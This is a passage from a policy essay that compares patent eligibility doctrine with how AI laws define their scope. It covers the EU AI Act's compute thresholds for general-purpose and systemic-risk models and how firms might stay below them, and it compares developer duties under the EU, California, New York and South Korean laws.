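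Legislators face a similar uncertainty when they assign duties. If a law makes the developer of a general-purpose model test it more thoroughly, the testing adds to the cost of every product built on the model, including harmless ones such as recipe planners. But if the developer finds and fixes a fault, all those products benefit too. Whether the developer should carry a duty therefore depends on whether it can reduce a particular risk across most uses, and not just on the model's generality.

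### One invention, two descriptions

In *Neilson v. Harford* (1841), an English court had to decide whether an inventor could patent a way of blowing heated air into furnaces. His discovery could accurately be described either as the principle that hot air smelts iron better than cold air, which nobody could own, or as one way of applying that principle, with a vessel for heating the air between the blowing apparatus and the furnace. As Shahshahani recounts, the judges upheld the patent by adopting the second description.

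The *Recentive* decision on concert schedules and broadcasters' maps depended on a similar choice. On the website Patent Docs, Das objects that the judges described the claims as making schedules and maps with generic mathematics. He would describe the trained model as a new machine, because training on past schedules, venues and ticket sales changes a network's weights and lets it do something it could not do before. Das concedes that Recentive's lawyers made the judges' description easy to justify, since the company's patents allowed for "any suitable machine learning technique" and listed several standard ones.

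Das would replace the *Alice* test with a direct test for pre-emption, which asks whether a claim covers every practical application of an abstract idea. The result would still depend on how a judge defines that idea. Recentive's claims leave almost all applications of machine learning free for others to use, but they might cover nearly all applications of machine learning to event scheduling.

A regulator has the same choice with the CV-screening tool, which can be described as generating text, comparing documents, or ranking job applicants. Only the last description makes the risk obvious. Broad legal definitions leave that choice to whoever applies them, and many are very broad. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) examined a hundred definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a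 sundial as AI, and another third had no definition.

Officials who write instructions for applying a legal test can also change its results without changing the law. Zuchniarz reports that the US patent office's grant rate for AI applications fell by over 10% in a single year after *Alice*. In 2019 the rate rose markedly, although Congress had not changed the statute and the Supreme Court had not ruled on eligibility again. He attributes the rise to new instructions for examiners, and estimates that they produce at least ten thousand extra AI patents a year, many of which courts might strike down. Some of that increase must have another cause, since inventors filed about fifteen thousand more AI applications in 2020 than in 2018. The higher grant rate is stronger evidence for his explanation. Legislators writing AI rules should expect guidelines on what counts as a high-risk use to have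 similar power.

### Writing to suit the test

Patent lawyers word claims to suit the eligibility tests. Adding an ordinary computer did not make the claims in *Alice* eligible, but it is enough to pass the first European test. Applicants can also claim a result and leave open how to achieve it. Samuel Morse, the telegraph pioneer, claimed the use of electromagnetism, "however developed", to print characters at a distance. The US Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1853 because it covered methods he had not invented. Shahshahani cites the legal scholar Kevin Collins's argument that the rules against such broad claims often fail with software, because an applicant can describe what a program does without specifying its structure.

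A patent applicant who narrows a claim to make it safer usually gives up some protection. A company that limits its claim to insulin pumps, for example, cannot stop a rival from using the same network in a thermostat. A regulated firm may give up much less by changing its wording. If it relabels its recruitment tool as an office assistant, it may keep the same customers, which is why EU officials want to look beyond a provider's stated purpose.

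Firms also often avoid a patent by building a substitute that falls outside the words of its claims, which patent lawyers call inventing around or designing around. American judges have praised this as a source of new inventions, though Freilich, in *The Dark Side of Creativity*, warns that some work-arounds go wrong.

Burk describes a rule tied to a particular technique that went wrong in agriculture. The EU strictly regulated crops that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed companies instead exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which caused random mutations, and kept the plants with useful traits. When Burk wrote, the mutated crops faced almost no regulation, although some had been withdrawn from sale because they contained raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide. Wang and colleagues use the same example to argue against AI rules that depend on a particular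 technique, because developers could switch to another technique and create the same risk.

Burk suggests that regulators could borrow patent law's doctrine of equivalents, under which a competitor who replaces part of a patented invention with a known substitute still infringes the patent. A regulator could likewise disregard trivial changes and let a firm escape a rule only if its alternative was a real innovation. For example, a firm could not escape by replacing its numerical scores for job applicants with "strong", "possible" and "weak". Burk also proposes that regulators might deliberately leave loopholes to encourage useful inventions. According to Written Description (2016), a blog that summarised his longer article, this would work only if innovating cost firms less than complying literally, lobbying or breaking the rule.

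Closing loopholes in this way makes the law less predictable. A firm could read the statute, conclude that its product wasn't covered, and later learn that an official considered it equivalent to one that was. The problem is more serious when the official can impose a large fine. Leaving loopholes open on purpose also seems a poor fit for AI, because regulators would have to predict which work-arounds would be safer than the products they replaced.

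### A low gate needs a strict test behind it

Europe's hardware test is easy to use, and it can be lenient because examiners then apply a stricter test to the patent claim.

American judges have used their eligibility test to dispose of weak patents early. They can often apply it before discovery, the expensive stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Zuchniarz puts the average cost of a patent suit at $3 million before damages, so an early decision matters a great deal to a small company facing a doubtful claim. Shahshahani approves of the speed but thinks judges are testing for the wrong thing. In his view, the patents in *Alice* and in *Bilski*, an earlier case about hedging financial risk, were bad because they were obvious. A quick test for abstractness rejects original ideas if they are abstract and lets through obvious ones that are concrete. He would allow judges to reject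 clearly obvious patents just as early, and to look hardest at fields with many poor patents, such as software and business methods.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, gives AI legislators a simple first test of their own. Wang and colleagues accept that such technical properties are easy to measure, but consider them poor guides to harm. A compute threshold might cover a climate model but miss a bot that spreads misinformation. They would use technical measures only if rules about uses and consequences were impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweighed the harms.

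A second test can correct only one of those mistakes. Officials can examine a climate model that the threshold catches and release it from further duties, but nobody examines the bot if the threshold misses it. Patent offices seldom have this problem, because inventors who want protection apply for it. A regulator's first test therefore needs to be broad, or officials need a way to bring in models that it missed.

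The second test is also harder to design for AI. A patent examiner compares a written claim with earlier documents. According to Wang and colleagues, evaluators of a general-purpose model have no single task to test it on, and its behaviour can change greatly with prompting and further training. A model's good results on exam questions may be a poor guide to how well it screens CVs.

### A regulated firm is more like a rival than an applicant

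A patent applicant wants to be inside the protected category and has to persuade an examiner by explaining the invention, whereas a regulated firm usually wants to be outside the category, or in a lighter one, and gains little by volunteering evidence that it belongs there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies this behaviour under the EU's AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and groups the strategies by whether a firm is trying to stay outside the Act altogether, qualify for an exemption from some of its provisions, or avoid a category with heavier duties.

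Such a firm is more like the applicant's competitors, who read a granted claim closely to find out what they can do without infringing it. In one respect, this makes Burk's work on inventing around more useful to AI regulators than the eligibility cases, because it starts from people who want to escape a rule. But competitors at least know what they are avoiding, since anyone can read a granted patent's claims and the wording rarely changes.

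An AI model can change considerably after its release, since its developer may update it and other firms may train it further or connect it to new tools. Wang and colleagues argue that once a firm has adapted a model and built it into a larger product, nobody can cleanly separate the original parts to decide who is responsible for what. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, says that AI agents, which act autonomously across changing tasks, fit neither the EU AI Act's high-risk category nor its category for general-purpose models. CERRE still thinks that giving one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale can be useful, because it avoids duplicate work, but that everyone in the chain needs to cooperate and share information afterwards. Patent law offers little guidance on that later stage, because an examiner's work on a claim normally ends when the patent office grants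 it.

Patents also have a different purpose from regulatory duties. A court in a patent dispute decides whether one company may stop another from using an invention, regardless of which company could make it safer. For a regulator, who can make a system safer is one of the most important questions, and the answer may include several companies. The developer, the software firm and the employer can each have a separate duty to prevent unfair hiring, whereas a patent is valuable because it excludes everyone without the owner's permission.

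Breadth counts against a patent applicant, but it may be the reason to regulate a model, because an error in a widely used model can affect many products at once. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider general-purpose models poor regulatory targets, and expect rules for them to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A hiring tool, a story generator and a coding assistant raise different concerns, so a rule that covers all of them can rely on little except shared technical properties such as size. Yet Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt the developers, because a small number of companies supply these models and keep control over what they release. Their objection is strongest for harms that depend on how someone uses a model, and weaker for faults present in every copy.

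### Six requirements for a legal definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) offers a way to compare such categories before they become law. A version revised after the European Commission's 2021 proposal lists six requirements drawn from American and EU legal principles. A definition should not be over-inclusive (covering cases that need no regulation) or under-inclusive (omitting cases that do). It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (easy to apply with the information people usually have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

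Europe's hardware rule is precise and workable, but it excludes very little. The later test for technical character is more selective but much less predictable, as the Emotional Perception case showed. The American test for abstract ideas is meant to be both workable and selective, but if Shahshahani is right, it is both over- and under-inclusive.

Schuett concludes that legislators should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. He recommends that they start with the risk they want to reduce and then define its main causes. He groups these causes into technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). The table gives his assessment, which he acknowledges is subjective.

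| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Not under-inclusive | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Precise | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| Understandable | Debatable | Met | Met | Met |
| Practicable | Debatable | Met | Met | Met |
| Flexible | Met | Unknown | Debatable | Met |

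Schuett recommends combining elements from these groups so that a law's definition targets a risk more precisely and is less over-inclusive. For example, a law might cover facial recognition for police work that uses supervised learning, which means training a system on labelled examples. Each added condition removes some harmless systems from the law's scope, but it also gives firms another way to avoid the law. Here, the police supplier could change its training method. A combination protects against under-inclusiveness only if the law covers systems that meet any one of the conditions.

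Defining the scope of rules by application is the best way to avoid over-inclusiveness, but a general-purpose model has no single application. Schuett sees a related difficulty in defining artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that would match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He thinks specific applications would be less useful for defining it, and he doubts that its generality can be defined without vagueness. He suggests naming narrower capabilities instead, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. He rates capabilities favourably based on examples like this and others that usually have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings. But the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", which are matters of degree.

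## How can a law say which models are general-purpose?

A law that covers models with "significant generality" needs a way to determine how much generality is enough. Legislators can describe it in words and leave officials and courts to apply the description. They can also set criteria based on the amount of computation used in training, how the finished model performs on tests, or how many people and businesses use it. The EU's AI Act uses all four methods, partly to identify general-purpose models and partly to pick out those with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

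### Describing generality in words

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns from data that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The article gives this only as a typical case, so a developer can't avoid the definition by training a model in some other way.

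That flexibility makes the definition vague. Translating into French and translating into German could count as one task or two. It is also unclear whether a model that writes mediocre contracts and mediocre poems performs those tasks "competently". Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's briefing, predicts litigation over whether particular models are general and versatile enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition.

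The Act's definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. On that reading, an AI company that kept its model private but used it to run a recruitment agency would still be covered.

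Most governments that define these models rely on descriptions too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in June and July 2026, worked from the full legal texts with some help from AI, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. The 101 instruments they kept range from binding laws to strategies and unpassed bills, and contain 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a closely related category, such as generative AI.

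Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions, all but Peru, South Africa and Switzerland, had at least one definition. In fifteen of the seventeen, the law or guidance covers a model if it fits a written description or produces a named kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical threshold and let officials designate individual models.

Many of the definitions barely address generality. Schwab and colleagues checked them for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Just over two thirds leave out the variety of tasks, and eighteen have none of the six features because they define generative AI by what it produces. Such a definition could cover a program that only draws company logos. Only the EU's definition has all six, although the researchers acknowledge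 that they built their list partly from the AI Act.

Schwab and colleagues classed half of the definitions as describing models and only four as describing systems in the AI Act's sense. Eight more use the word "system" but list features of a model. With such wording, a model developer and a software firm that builds on its model could each argue that the rule applies to the other.

Of the twenty binding instruments in the study, fifteen impose obligations without defining the class of AI they apply to, while nearly half of the non-binding ones contain a definition. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments define AI most precisely where precision matters least. A binding rule doesn't always need a definition, though. One of the fifteen, a 2026 resolution of Brazil's electoral court, regulates people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and officials can apply it without asking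 whether a general-purpose model produced the material. This resembles Schuett's advice to start from the risk rather than the term "AI". A missing definition does more harm when legislators want to bind developers, who need to know whether a model is covered before they release it.

### Counting the computation

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a numerical threshold to the Act's description. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language or images or video from text. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10²³ is 1 followed by 23 zeros. Language can be text or speech, and text includes computer code.

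The Commission decided that listing every task a general-purpose model must perform was unworkable. It started instead from the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. It added the condition about outputs because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which other kinds of output don't allow to the same extent.

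The two measures sometimes give different results. An annex to the guidelines estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters but used only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP and had no condition about outputs. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of its example models were unrepresentative. These were small models that universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The test still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had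 identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP when the guidelines came out, and perhaps 126 more.

The test is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP passes the test because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines reach the same result for models that only turn text into speech, sharpen images or compose songs. Chess programs and weather models fail the test regardless of compute because they produce neither language nor pictures from text. The test therefore excludes the climate model that Wang and colleagues expected a compute threshold to cover by mistake. In the other direction, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Developers can start with the compute threshold,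 but unusual cases still depend on the vague wording of Article 3(63), which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

A developer can estimate its position before training starts. For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more are used to calculate how the parameter should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

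Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 63 times the EU's line for general-purpose models, but below the two higher lines that the EU and California use for the most advanced models.

| Line | What it identifies | Does the 70-billion model cross it? | Training tokens at which it would cross |
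|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | A general-purpose model, under the EU guidelines | Yes | About 240 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A model that the AI Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities | No | About 24 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A frontier model, under California's law | No | About 240 trillion |

The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of it. This makes no difference to the 70-billion model. But a company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is within the permitted error, and crossed the 10²⁵ threshold without knowing it.

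### Finding the most advanced models

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes such capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and additional duties follow. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can build on) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

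A provider can contest the EU presumption, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. Benchmark results, or forecasts of them, can help show that the model lags behind the leading ones. Safety measures do not help the provider's case, because the Commission regards a model with good safeguards as one whose risks still need managing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability alone should not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk separately, in terms of significant effects on the EU market, so on this reading a model must also present such a risk. The guidelines leave some room for this argument, since they let a provider claim that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities.

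The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it, but the capabilities it is supposed to indicate are relative to the best models of the day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading systems doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow tenfold in about twenty months and 64-fold in three years. More and more models well behind the leaders would then cross the threshold, and each provider would have to accept the heavier duties or argue that its model should be exempt.

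Better training methods have the opposite effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that they reduce the compute needed to build a highly capable system, so a fixed threshold eventually misses models as capable as those it once covered. Someone who wants to regulate only the leading models would raise the threshold over time, while someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would lower it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it.

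Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. If the EU adopted California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the French developer Mistral AI would fall below it, judging by the compute estimates that Schwab and colleagues used. Experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

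The Commission can change the threshold without legislators amending the Act, and its FAQ says it must do so when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated web page, describes the threshold as "currently under review". Schwab and colleagues, whose data run to 30 July 2026, still give it as 10²⁵.

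### Staying under the line

A company can build a strong model below a compute threshold by relying on computation the law doesn't count. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. They do count the compute used to generate its outputs, including outputs the developer discards, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible.

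The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could replace a trillion of its training tokens with text from a stronger model with 500 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 7.3 × 10²⁴. The total stays below 10²⁵ even if the stronger model took a hundred times as much compute to train. If the developer published the text, it might not even have to count the extra 10²⁴. If the stronger model belonged to a competitor, the developer might have to guess how many parameters it had.

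The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's life cycle, so a company can't change how its own large model is classified by modifying it later. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that smaller variants therefore remain general-purpose if the larger model they came from met the test. When another firm modifies the model, a separate rule applies, based on how much compute the modification uses.

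Developers can also use more computation after training, when the model runs. A model may give better answers if it reasons at length or produces many attempts and selects the best, and none of that computation counts as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds don't count compute used at run time. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy run-time computation among four ways to reach leading capabilities below a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model. The EU's counting rules partly address those three, because a developer that builds existing weights into a new model must include the compute that produced them.

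A compute threshold is harder to apply when a company combines several models. If it merges the weights of five models into one, the guidelines add up the compute used for all five. If it leaves them separate and writes a program that sends legal questions to one and medical questions to another, each model probably counts alone, even though a customer might see a single assistant. Under Sun and colleagues' test, parts that can each produce an inference on their own are separate models. Five such models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 2 × 10²⁵, but none would cross the EU's threshold.

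These gaps matter less if compute is only a first filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends it as an indirect but practical measure, because officials can state it objectively and act on it early. Developers allocate chips before a large training run, so the EU expects them to estimate the run's total compute in advance and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross 10²⁵. No test of a finished model can give that much warning. The estimate is also easy to make, since a developer already knows how many parameters and tokens it plans to use.

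Checking someone else's estimate is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators rely on the figures companies report and have no independent technical way to find a training run that a company has left out or split up. The guidelines' other formula might help. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the guidelines assume in one example, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million chip-hours. A run of that size should leave invoices and usage logs that an inspector could compare with the reported total, though these wouldn't show what a developer had borrowed through distillation.

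### Testing capability and measuring reach

Regulators care about compute mainly because it tends to go with capability, and the Act also allows them to assess capability directly, using "indicators and benchmarks". The Commission has said it may one day use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The definition would then cover a distilled model that performs as well as the larger one it was distilled from, and exclude a model that performs poorly despite being trained with a lot of compute.

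But a capability test comes after the developer has built the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A provider contesting its classification wants a low score, and can get one by prompting the model badly or testing it without the tools that customers will use. The guidelines partly anticipate this by strongly advising providers to describe the tools and the length of input they expect the model to handle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which is about when governments should be able to halt AI development, rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they may miss unknown risks. It would instead use them to recalibrate the compute threshold as models improve. That approach seems sensible for classification too, since developers would keep a threshold they can check in advance and officials would have evidence for changing it.

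Reach measures how widely people are exposed to a model, and a mediocre model inside thousands of products may do more damage than a brilliant one with fifty users. The European Commission lists the number of users, scalability, access to tools and evaluations of capability among the criteria officials can consider when they designate a model. But usage is hard to predict before release, and a count of registered customers can mislead. The CV-screening firm might have one account with its model developer while hundreds of employers use its tool. Anyone can run an open-weight model without registering, so its developer may have no reliable figure to report.

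Designation matters most for models that no compute threshold would identify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein-generating model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The paper argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 anyway, because Article 51 lets officials weigh other properties, such as the type of input and output. But under the Act only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and a protein model doesn't produce language or pictures in the sense of the July 2025 test. The Commission would first have to use the exception for unusual models and explain why designing many kinds of protein amounts to "a wide range of distinct tasks". If it could not, a model with serious biological risks might be exempt from these duties because it was too specialised.

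A panel of independent scientists can issue a formal alert asking the Commission to consider designating a model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026, and in November they were still deciding what to work on first, with chemical and biological risks among the subjects. The criteria they would apply may stay rough for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists the review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the systemic-risk criteria among the work it had postponed.

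## What is asked of model providers, and why start with them?

The 70-billion-parameter model from the compute calculation is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but below the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have to meet the basic duties in Article 53 of the Act but not the heavier ones in Article 55. Both articles apply to the provider of the model, whatever other firms build with it.

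### The European duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text as amended in July 2026, lists four duties for model providers. A provider must write and update technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request. It must supply separate information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect notices from rightholders who object to data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

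For the CV-screening firm, the most important requirement is that developers give downstream firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. According to the European Commission's FAQ, developers should provide this information without waiting for a request, and it should cover acceptable uses, input and output formats, the tools needed for integration, and the origin and selection of the training data. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it does not require a test of how the model treats career gaps. The firm could therefore receive everything the article requires and still know very little about how the model ranks warehouse workers.

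Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware behind it from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

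These obligations begin before there is a finished product. Under the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess risks continuously from then on, and more thoroughly before important decisions.

The two articles do not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025, supplies much of the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes some of the safety commitments. Signatories check whether a model could automate AI research, tell the AI Office how they have used it to develop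 or oversee other models, and continue with development or release only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory proposes its own standard for acceptable risk and must justify it to the AI Office.

Signing is voluntary, and the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until one exists, a company may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance, but gets no such presumption. A company that refuses to sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign, PPC Land reported, but it has the same duties as signatories. The AI Office promised that for the first year, which ended in August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good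 faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no safety standard for the models themselves, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, though competitors, journalists and the state could all read it.

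New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments to align the two when she signed it in December 2025. South Korea's framework act on AI is closer to Article 55, since it requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle and report the results to the science ministry. It places these duties on developers of AI *systems* but selects the systems by training compute, which is a property of the model. A Korean software firm that builds on another company's model could reasonably ask which of the two has to do the assessment.

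| Law | Status | Which developers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training summary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | As above | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | As above |
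| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Published risk framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, with duties due to start on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
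| South Korea, framework act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | Developers of AI systems above a compute threshold | Risk assessment, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

Unlike the European and Korean laws, the two state laws are at risk of pre-emption, which means that Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to ask his advisers to draft legislation to displace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so pre-emption requires either an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about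 AI, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That probably makes it harder to pass a ban on state rules that puts nothing in their place, though Congress could still replace them with national ones.

### Why begin with the developer

Suppose training leaves a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's software. Every product that contains the model, including the CV-screening tool, has this ability too unless somebody removes or blocks it. The developer, with access to the weights and to earlier versions, can look for it once and fix it for everyone who uses the new version. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

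Developers also tend to be better equipped for this work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that providers of general-purpose models usually have more technical expertise and resources than the firms that build on them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, deployers are often smaller and less technically able, even though they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. There are also far fewer developers of advanced models than application firms, so a small regulator can question each developer in detail. Only the developer has evidence of what went into the training data, which tests an earlier version failed, and what its engineers changed as a result.

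The argument is weaker when the danger lies in the use. A security engineer and a burglar may ask a model the same question about a lock, and the developer sees only the question. The maker of a task-specific system generally knows what its customers will do with it and often works with them, but Wang and colleagues think many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. They link this to a general reluctance to hold the makers of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harm when the systems have substantial lawful uses.

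This is a good reason not to make the developer answer for unfair hiring, and the AI Act mostly doesn't. Article 53 requires the developer to provide information, not to ensure fair results, and Article 55 covers large-scale harm. The objection is weaker against testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, because that ability varies much less with the product built around the model. But a developer that tests only the bare model may underestimate what it can do once an application firm adds internet access and other tools. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that firms that build agents in turn need assurances from developers about how the model behaves.

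Open-weight models present a different difficulty because anyone can copy the weights once they are published, and no recall will reach every copy. People can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Article 55 requires risk reduction throughout the life cycle, but a developer can't patch or monitor copies on other people's computers. A duty to monitor use therefore achieves little, and testing before release is more important because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded if later tests find a problem. If the developer is in a country with no such rules and does no business in the EU, European regulators may be able to reach only the companies that use the model.

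To address this problem, a government might require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. In the United States, that would raise a free speech question under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. In *Bernstein* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, reasoning that programmers use it to exchange ideas.

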